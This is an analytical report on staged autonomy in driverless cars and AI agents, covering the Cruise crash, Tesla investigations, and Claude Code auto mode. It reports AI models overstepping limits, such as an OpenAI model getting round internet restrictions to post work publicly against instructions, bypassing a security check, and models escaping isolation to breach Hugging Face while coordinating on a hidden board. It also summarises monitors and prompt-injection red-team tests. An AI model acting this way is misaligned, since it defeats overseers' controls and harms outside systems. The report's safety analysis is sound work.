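Surveys cover use across many products, but in less detail. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure could include organisations where one team is running a trial and organisations where thousands of agents are changing customer records. It also does not show whether anyone checks the agents' work.

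A survey of which companies use agents would not detect a company reducing its agents' autonomy, because the company would still count as a user. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report from 23 November, says that all major US banks use agents, in areas such as payments and wealth management. After OpenAI's models broke into outside systems in July, for example, several of these banks restricted which systems their own agents could reach, which credentials they held, how long they could run and how much work they could do.

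The banks are also keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did. They are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent, and testing backup procedures for work such as loan processing and fraud detection, which would otherwise stop when the agent was disconnected. The report relies on unnamed sources and gives no figures, so it does not show how many agents lost permissions or how much access they lost. According to those sources, no bank had suffered such an incident.

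### Warning signs and who holds the data

Total use is a poor warning sign by itself, because much of it may be harmless or well supervised. Risk is more likely to be rising when unchecked or hard-to-reverse actions grow faster than total use.

| Warning sign | Who can measure it |
|---|---|
| Unapproved, irreversible actions grow faster than total actions | Developers for their own products, customers for agents they build |
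| People approve requests faster and reject fewer, but miss planted errors | Employers and product developers |
| A growing share of tool calls combines high risk with high autonomy | Model providers, from partial records |
| Drivers look away for more of each mile with the feature on | Carmakers with cabin cameras |
| Serious crashes increase in number even as the rate falls | Carmakers, and regulators that receive crash reports |

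*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with planted errors. A falling rejection rate, like a falling disengagement rate, may only mean that reviewers have become less careful.

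Most of this information is private. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, said that Anthropic can measure autonomy in ways nobody else can because it has access to Claude Code's records. But employers can collect some of the same data. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured turn length from customers' own Claude Code records and combined it with data on their GitHub work. In driving, carmakers hold the mileage and camera data.

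The data needed to calculate a harm rate are often split between organisations. For example, Anthropic can see that an agent requested a trade, but not always whether the trade took place or lost money. A bank knows about its own loss but can't see whether the same model made similar mistakes at other banks. Unless they combine their records, neither can tell how often the model causes harm across all its users.

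## What incidents revealed and how deployments were reversed

A single incident can show that a failure is possible and, if the records are good, how it happened, but not how often it happens. If a fleet has one serious crash in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval for its true crash rate runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. One incident can still disprove a claim that a failure never happens, which even a very long clean record cannot prove. Incidents are also a biased sample, because companies and regulators investigate failures that hurt someone or become public, and often don't hear of near misses with the same cause.

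### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

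The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators.

Exponent found no broken part or software fault. The woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact rather than make an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stopped there, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map led the software to search for another place. The software never recognised that someone was underneath, and the car finally stopped because its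 wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a fault.

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the first impact, and that a human driver probably couldn't have. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses figures from Exponent's report to argue that the car could have stopped if it had braked as soon as the woman entered its lane. She was then about 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. If it could brake at 7 m/s², it needed about 16 feet to stop, which left roughly a fifth of a second to react. A computer could react that quickly, but a person could not.

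Koopman also criticises the robotaxi's behaviour before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

The second movement is much harder to defend. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. They could have prevented much of the dragging only if the car had been designed to wait for them.

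### Incomplete disclosure and suspended permits

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met regulators later that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash at the meetings and answer any questions. Internet problems probably interrupted the video for NHTSA and the California DMV, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to them. City officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon and immediately asked why the car had moved again.

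Cruise showed journalists a shorter clip that ended before the dragging. According to NHTSA, two of the company's written crash reports also left out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise could still test its cars with safety drivers.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But Cruise and GM were its clients, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced that the company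 would also pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. That admission undercuts Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent.

### Why earlier evidence had not predicted the crash

Quinn Emanuel described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving. That may not be quite right, because a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian at 1.4 mph in August, and an ambulance crew took the person away. Either way, five million miles was too short a distance to reveal this failure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the same software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have about a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision.

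More testing with safety drivers would probably not have revealed the problem either, because a driver would have kept the car still after the impact. Koopman argues that this is a reason to have kept safety drivers. Cruise's cars had already obstructed emergency crews and blocked traffic, which he takes as a sign that the company removed them too soon. Those incidents showed that the software handled unusual situations badly, but not that it might drag someone. The incidents may even have made the design worse, since Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars could have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

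Engineers could have found the failure in simulation if they had thought to test for it. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and simulating similar situations, then wrote an update that would have kept the car still. A collision test that ends at the moment of impact would have missed the problem, because the car made its worst decision afterwards. Koopman notes that Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian in such a crash an "insane hypothetical", and engineers who see a situation that way are unlikely to write a test for it.

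### The investigations of Tesla's supervised system

NHTSA is investigating a different failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). On 17 October 2024, it opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes in conditions such as glare or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). By March 2026, according to Electrek, the inquiry covered nine incidents, with one death and one injury, and NHTSA was examining six more that might be related. Chakraborty (2026) reports that the agency extended the inquiry to 3.2 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall.

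NHTSA (2026) found further crashes in which FSD did not detect that its view had deteriorated, or did not warn the driver in time. In each crash, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who has come to rely on warnings may therefore get no warning when glare impairs the cameras, which is when the driver most needs one.

The nine crashes show how a sensor problem could plausibly lead to a collision, which is enough reason to look for a defect. The crash rate in poor visibility is unknown because there is no figure for miles driven in those conditions.

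Tesla has developed an update to better detect poor visibility, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The inquiry was therefore still open more than 20 months after it began, and drivers could continue using the system in the meantime.

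A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and crossing into oncoming lanes. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation, then still preliminary, covered 58 incidents. NHTSA was also examining how Tesla reports crashes. The Cruise case showed that an incomplete crash report can delay a regulator's response as well as distort the statistics.

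An earlier recall shows why regulators need to check whether a software fix works after it is installed, particularly when it depends on how drivers respond. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It sent the cars an over-the-air update with more warnings. Four months later, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

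### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of its staff access to a model it had trained to work alone for long periods, and monitored the model during that use. The model behaved in ways that tests designed for shorter tasks had not revealed, and OpenAI paused its use.

In one incident, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to an internal Slack channel. Under the public benchmark's instructions, participants were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the work publicly. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions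 to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it.

OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because a series of individually acceptable steps could lead to something the user would never approve. It added a monitor that examines a session as a whole and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, built new tests from the incidents, and made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions.

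To test the new monitoring, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports, without publishing counts, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all those they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on a shared computing system, which failed only because it timed out. Judging severity by the result can therefore make a dangerous action look minor.

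On 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited internal access. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face. Both statements could be true because the breach happened during security evaluations with reduced safeguards.

### The Hugging Face breach

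OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing several models' hacking abilities in July. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to Fortune (2026), an analysis by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, focused on how the agents used a hidden message board to coordinate the attack.

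CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis can explain how the attack unfolded but is less useful for judging why OpenAI did not act on the earlier warnings.

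OpenAI also took time to recognise that its own agents were responsible, and a company can't stop an agent promptly if it doesn't know what the agent is doing. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

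OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out plans to isolate the company's research systems better, test their security regularly and monitor models' written reasoning. The company is also changing how it trains and evaluates models, and putting one central team in charge of incident response. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the breach a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as people intend, as much as of security. Better isolation would limit the damage from misaligned behaviour but would not remove the models' tendency towards it.

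### Ways of reversing a deployment

The word "rollback" suggests a return to an earlier state, but in these cases companies and regulators could only limit further harm.

| Means of rollback | Example | Time taken | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit suspension | California DMV stops Cruise's driverless operations | 22 days after the crash | The woman's injuries |
| Pause by the operator | Cruise stops its driverless fleet in every city | 24 days after the crash | Driverless trips made since the crash |
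| Remote software update | Cruise updates its supervised test cars | Within 31 days of the crash | Distrust caused by the incomplete disclosure |
| Access restriction | OpenAI pauses internal use of its long-running model | Not disclosed | Work the model had already published |

A permit suspension works even if the company disagrees with it, but only if the regulator knows what happened. Cruise's chief executive had justified keeping the cars on the road by calling the crash an extremely rare event. Cruise's later estimate of one such collision per 10 million to 100 million miles gives that argument some support. But the company did not have the estimate until 26 October, more than three weeks after the crash, so it had kept the cars on the road without knowing how large the risk was.

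Cruise could stop its whole fleet at once because it or GM owned every car. Tesla's customers own their cars, but Tesla can update millions of them remotely, which is faster than repairing them in garages. It still takes time to establish that an update solves the problem without causing new ones. A company that isn't sure of the cause can restrict a feature first and repair it later, though this also takes the feature away from people who use it safely.

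A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can restrict access to it almost immediately, but it cannot recall output that others have already seen or copied. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants in the competition had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The consequences were harmless in this case, but a developer would be equally unable to recall a stolen password or a private file.

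Pausing training prevents a model from becoming more capable while engineers investigate, but it does not stop copies already in use, which a developer may have to shut down separately after an incident. If a developer holds a model back before release, as Mint reported OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it has no product to withdraw from customers.

### Internal use as a stage

A heading in OpenAI's technical report states that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. The company therefore protected its public products better than the research in which the breach occurred. Evaluators have to switch off some safeguards to measure capability, such as a model's usual refusals during a hacking test, but they can still run the model on an isolated network with a monitor that stops it if it leaves the test.

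The models' first use inside the company was already a stage of deployment, because they could reach outside systems and harm people who had not agreed to take part. A test car on a public road poses the same kind of risk, so California requires a permit and a trained safety driver before a company can begin testing there, even if the car carries no passengers. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company could return to that narrower stage, with a person in each car who could stop it. A comparable rule for AI developers would apply before the first long unattended run. It would require proof that the network isolation works, a monitor that can halt the model, and someone on duty to act on the monitor's warnings.

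## One AI agent feature from user approval to automatic default

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which an automated check reviews most of the agent's actions so the user does not have to approve them. Actions that the check classifies as safe go ahead. If it blocks an action as risky, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default in August. The change affected only who or what checks the agent's actions and added no new capability. To support the change, Anthropic published an experiment with paid testers, a comparison of real sessions, and the results of two outside tests.

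### The stages

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Some programmers avoided the interruptions by switching off all permission checks, which Anthropic considered unsafe unless the agent ran in an isolated environment where it couldn't reach anything valuable.

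Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists auto mode as a research preview. The preview began with customers on the Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve auto mode's use and that it ran only on newer models. Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, because its check could allow a risky action when the user's intent was unclear or when it lacked information about the user's systems.

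| Date in 2026 | Who was affected | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Team plan | Optional preview |
| May | Pro plan | Optional |
| June | Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services | Optional |
| 14 August | Individual and Team plans | Default in Claude Code |
| 28 September | Every plan and provider | Default in Claude Code's terminal and code-editor sessions |
| Late October | Individual and Team plans | Default in most Claude apps |

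Anthropic announced the August change a week in advance in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which did not repeat the advice about isolated environments. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the check uses, which removed one reason to turn it off.

Users of the preview, or their employers, had chosen auto mode. A default also reaches people who have never thought about the choice and may be less aware of what the check can miss, so evidence from the optional stages applies less strongly to them.

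In August, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through the API or cloud services, to give administrators time to review the change. It became their starting mode on 28 September, about six weeks after it did for individual users, according to the product's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Administrators can still set a different default or turn auto mode off. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that on 12 November the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health privacy, still started with manual approval. For the Claude apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

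### What manual approval had become

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the company put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. They evidently do object when a request seems to deserve thought, although a plan also raises questions of taste unrelated to safety.

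Users' settings are stronger evidence that approval had weakened. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. It also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips every check or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks off.

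These figures fit Anthropic's February 2026 study, in which experienced users skipped approval more often than newcomers. They also mean that auto mode increases supervision for people who had switched off every check and reduces it for those who read every command. Auto mode also suspends a user's broadest rules, so commands that used to run unchecked now go through the automated check.

The August change automatically moved only users who had left the old default, manual approval, in place. Users who had chosen a different default might see a one-time offer to switch, and those whose administrator had fixed the setting saw no change. Manual approval, rather than no approval, is therefore the right comparison for judging the decision.

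### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

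Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands were caught by either the testers or auto mode but not both, so the rest of this table can be calculated.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If these testers had also reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, they would have caught six of the 116 it missed, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. An approval step that people perform by habit would therefore add almost nothing to the automated check, and it would interrupt them dozens of times.

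The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline resembles the loss of attention that researchers have measured in drivers who supervise automation. Some of the decline may have another cause, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

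The artificial project probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work, because they had no database of their own to lose and their job was to finish the task. A programmer has more reason to stop and read a command that would delete a customer's records. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the direction of the error is uncertain. The error would have to be enormous to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

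The choice of commands creates a bigger doubt about the 89%. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, but many harmful commands look ordinary. Deleting a folder called "old" may be routine cleanup, or it may destroy the only copy of someone's work. The owner might know which, but an automated check can distinguish the two only if it has the relevant information. Auto mode's advantage over a person could be smaller on such commands.

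The precision of the 89% figure also depends on how many different commands the study used, which Anthropic does not report. If there were 20, each shown to about 50 testers, then 89% mostly means that the check recognised about 18 of them, which is consistent with a true rate from 68% to 99%. The human figure would be less affected because different people judged each command.

Finally, the experiment measured only missed dangers, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives some indication of how often blocks interrupt normal work. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he had encountered made sense, but Gusto did not publish how many were mistaken.

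### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

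Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The monitoring presumably flags sessions that look suspicious, so the share of all sessions that cause serious harm should be far lower.

The comparison also depends on how often monitoring flags sessions in each mode. Suppose people run a million sessions in each mode and monitoring flags 1,000 of the manual ones, of which 63 (6.3%) contain serious harm. If monitoring also flags 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 of them (2.4%) contain serious harm, and auto mode is much safer. But if it flags 3,000, 72 do, and auto mode does slightly more harm. The advantage disappears once monitoring flags auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

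A difference of that size is possible. People can leave auto mode to work for hours, and a longer session contains more actions that could trigger a flag. A longer session also gets more work done, so harm per action would be a fairer measure than harm per session. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many sessions and actions occurred in each mode and how many were flagged.

The users were different too. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and at its launch Anthropic had advised using it in isolated environments. For anyone who followed that advice, the agent could reach fewer live systems, which would lower the rate of serious harm whether or not the check worked. Unlike the experiment, the usage comparison covers real projects in which nobody had planted the danger. Their results agree, but the experiment is better evidence that the check itself makes the difference.

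### The outside tests

Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to attack auto mode. One of them, Apollo Research, tested it before and after Anthropic strengthened the check. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% comes from deliberately difficult attacks and is not an estimate for normal work.

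Trajectory Labs tested resistance to prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex with a comparable automated check. OpenAI released a new version of that check shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the figure may already have been out of date.

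By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario nearly always end the same way, there are only 72 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. At those upper limits, 10,000 encounters with malicious instructions would produce about 40 and 400 successful attacks, respectively.

The zero is also weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because Anthropic's newest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% with every check switched off. If that average covers three models with 720 attempts each, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. Nearly all the resistance came from the models, so the test could show almost nothing about what the check adds. The difference between having a check and having none was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when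 it had full access and no check.

Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, which targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who adapts to the current version may succeed more often. On 27 August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that a security researcher had found an attack that worked against auto mode.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, had asked for more independent confirmation when Anthropic first announced the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and prefers to keep an agent away from any data or tools it could do harm with if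 someone misdirected it, because that protection does not depend on recognising an attack.

His request is reasonable because Anthropic ran or paid for all the evidence it published, and it benefits if people let the agent do more. Apollo and Trajectory Labs are separate companies, but they worked under arrangements with Anthropic. A more independent test would let outsiders choose the attacks and the commands, and publish the results whatever they were.

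### Habitual clicking and careful review

Anthropic set out to establish whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This is a sensible minimum for a default that replaces such clicking, but a low one, because the average includes users who approve everything. A programmer who reads every command carefully may be less safe after the change, even if users as a group are safer.

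None of the published evidence measures careful reviewers. Even the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it only 17% of the time. A better comparison would measure how many dangerous commands experienced programmers miss when they look for them in projects they know well. They might well beat 89% on a few dozen commands, but they are much less likely to do so on hundreds of prompts a day, so careful review of everything is a somewhat unrealistic alternative to auto mode.

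People can carefully review a small number of important actions, and Anthropic still advises them to do so for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. An organisation can require a person's approval for particular tools in every mode instead of relying on each user to remember.

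Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic customers already divide their work this way. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who checks each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, the driverless-car developer, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each comment the agent proposes on a colleague's work. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. None of the three companies sells auto mode, so they have no reason to exaggerate its limits, but Anthropic chose which customers to feature.

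This division works only if people can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. A careful user could easily have classed that request as routine. Auto mode blocked the action, which supports running the check even when a person is also reviewing. Anthropic selected the incident as an example of success, so it can't be used to estimate how often the check misses similar mistakes.

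Auto mode can also increase exposure by letting agents do more work. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once, and one of his agents worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, about an eighth as many. If the same rates held in real use, the agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands as before to cancel the benefit. Greater use is unlikely to do that at once, but it could cancel much of the benefit over a year or two of rapid growth.

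The extension to most Claude apps in October needs its own evidence. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the published data are specifically for Claude Code. Unlike most changes to code, an email can't be taken back once the agent sends it. People may also be better or worse at noticing a wrong recipient than a dangerous command. Anthropic could find out by repeating its experiment with altered emails and calendar invitations before it makes auto mode the default for Enterprise customers' apps.

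## How regulators and AI developers decide that the next stage may begin

Anthropic decided by itself that auto mode was ready to become the default in Claude Code. In Europe, China and California, a carmaker needs government permission to sell an eyes-off feature, and officials have to judge evidence that the company collected. Regulators increasingly want that evidence as a safety case. AI developers have started to use the term too, although they usually judge their own cases.

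### A safety case for an eyes-off highway feature

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also includes rebuttals, which are reasons the claim might be false, and responses to them.

Suppose a carmaker wants to let people read while the car drives on highways. The carmaker's main claim is that the car will be at least as safe as one with a competent and careful driver. Nobody can test that directly before release, so engineers divide it into narrower claims. For example, the car must detect obstacles in time, and it must detect when rain takes it outside its operating conditions. The table uses invented figures to illustrate another of these claims.

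| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the person ignores a request to take over, the car stops without an unreasonable risk of injury |
| Argument | Requests are rare, most people respond, and the car slows gently with its hazard lights on |
| Evidence | Road tests: one request per 500 miles. Trials with volunteers: 3% ignored the request. Simulation: one stop in 1,000 led to an injury crash |
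| Rebuttal | The simulated stops were in daylight on roads with a shoulder. A car that stops in a live lane at night is much more likely to be hit |

With these figures, the car would make an unattended stop about every 16,700 miles, and one of those stops would lead to an injury crash every 16.7 million miles. American roads average one reported injury per 1.3 million miles, so the risk looks small. But if the rebuttal is right and one stop in 50 leads to an injury crash, there would be one every 830,000 miles, and this cause alone would injure people more often than human drivers do.

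The carmaker can answer the rebuttal with more evidence from simulated stops at night and on bridges. It can redesign the car to continue slowly to the next shoulder or exit. Or it can narrow the claim, as Mercedes-Benz did when it restricted the American version of Drive Pilot to daylight.

The company can also use the argument to decide what to monitor after release. It should expect about 60 ignored requests over the first million miles. If there are 200, owners are less attentive than the volunteers were, and the company can restrict the feature before anyone is hurt. The problem would take far longer to show up in crash counts.

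New UN rules, adopted in June 2026, require a claim of this kind. *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules separate features that rely on a person as a fallback from those that don't. A feature that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.

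### When authors argue for the answer they want

A company writes a safety case to get permission to proceed. In the example, its engineers could choose to simulate only daylight stops and recruit only alert volunteers, and everything they reported would still be true. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

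The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left many hazards unresolved. He proposed calling such documents "risk cases" to direct attention to what might go wrong.

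Defenders of safety cases reply that someone independent should review them. A reviewer can look for missing rebuttals, ask for the raw data and rerun the simulation under night-time conditions. This is a good answer if the reviewer has enough access and expertise, and if somebody can refuse permission to proceed when the case is weak. Formal independence does not guarantee a competent review. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, for failing to do that job properly.

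The main alternative is a fixed test with a pass mark, which leaves less room for persuasion. American federal vehicle standards work this way. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the law requires those standards to be specific and objective. A fixed test suits brakes, but engineers could tune a driving system's software to the tested situations, and the test would then show little about how the system handles other situations.

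### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems at Level 3 and above. They share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, the first, now numbered Regulation 185, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Those countries are likely to include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. The second, a global technical regulation, is a template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China.

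A country that voted for the template does not have to adopt it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is supposed to begin its own process for incorporating the rules, and must give the forum written reasons if it decides it can't. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations. China told a UN meeting in January that it was basing national rules on the draft but adding more detailed provisions, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

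Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules require four main kinds of evidence. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing hazards throughout the product's life, and internal and external auditors must check it periodically. The manufacturer must also combine simulation with track and road tests, and show that the simulator is credible. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, stresses that no single testing method is enough. The manufacturer must then submit a safety case. After release,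 it must monitor the cars and report safety incidents, aided by an on-board data recorder.

The rules set no numerical limit on crashes. They require that the system's driving not cause a collision and that the system reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules depend more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A numerical limit would have been very hard to check before release because it takes so many miles of driving to measure a rate of serious crashes.

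The overall standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is stricter than the average-driver baseline in most crash comparisons. But proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers decide how to apply the standard, and treats no approach as better than another. One company might simulate an attentive driver, as Waymo has done. Another might list what a good driver does, such as keeping a safe distance, and show that its car does the same.

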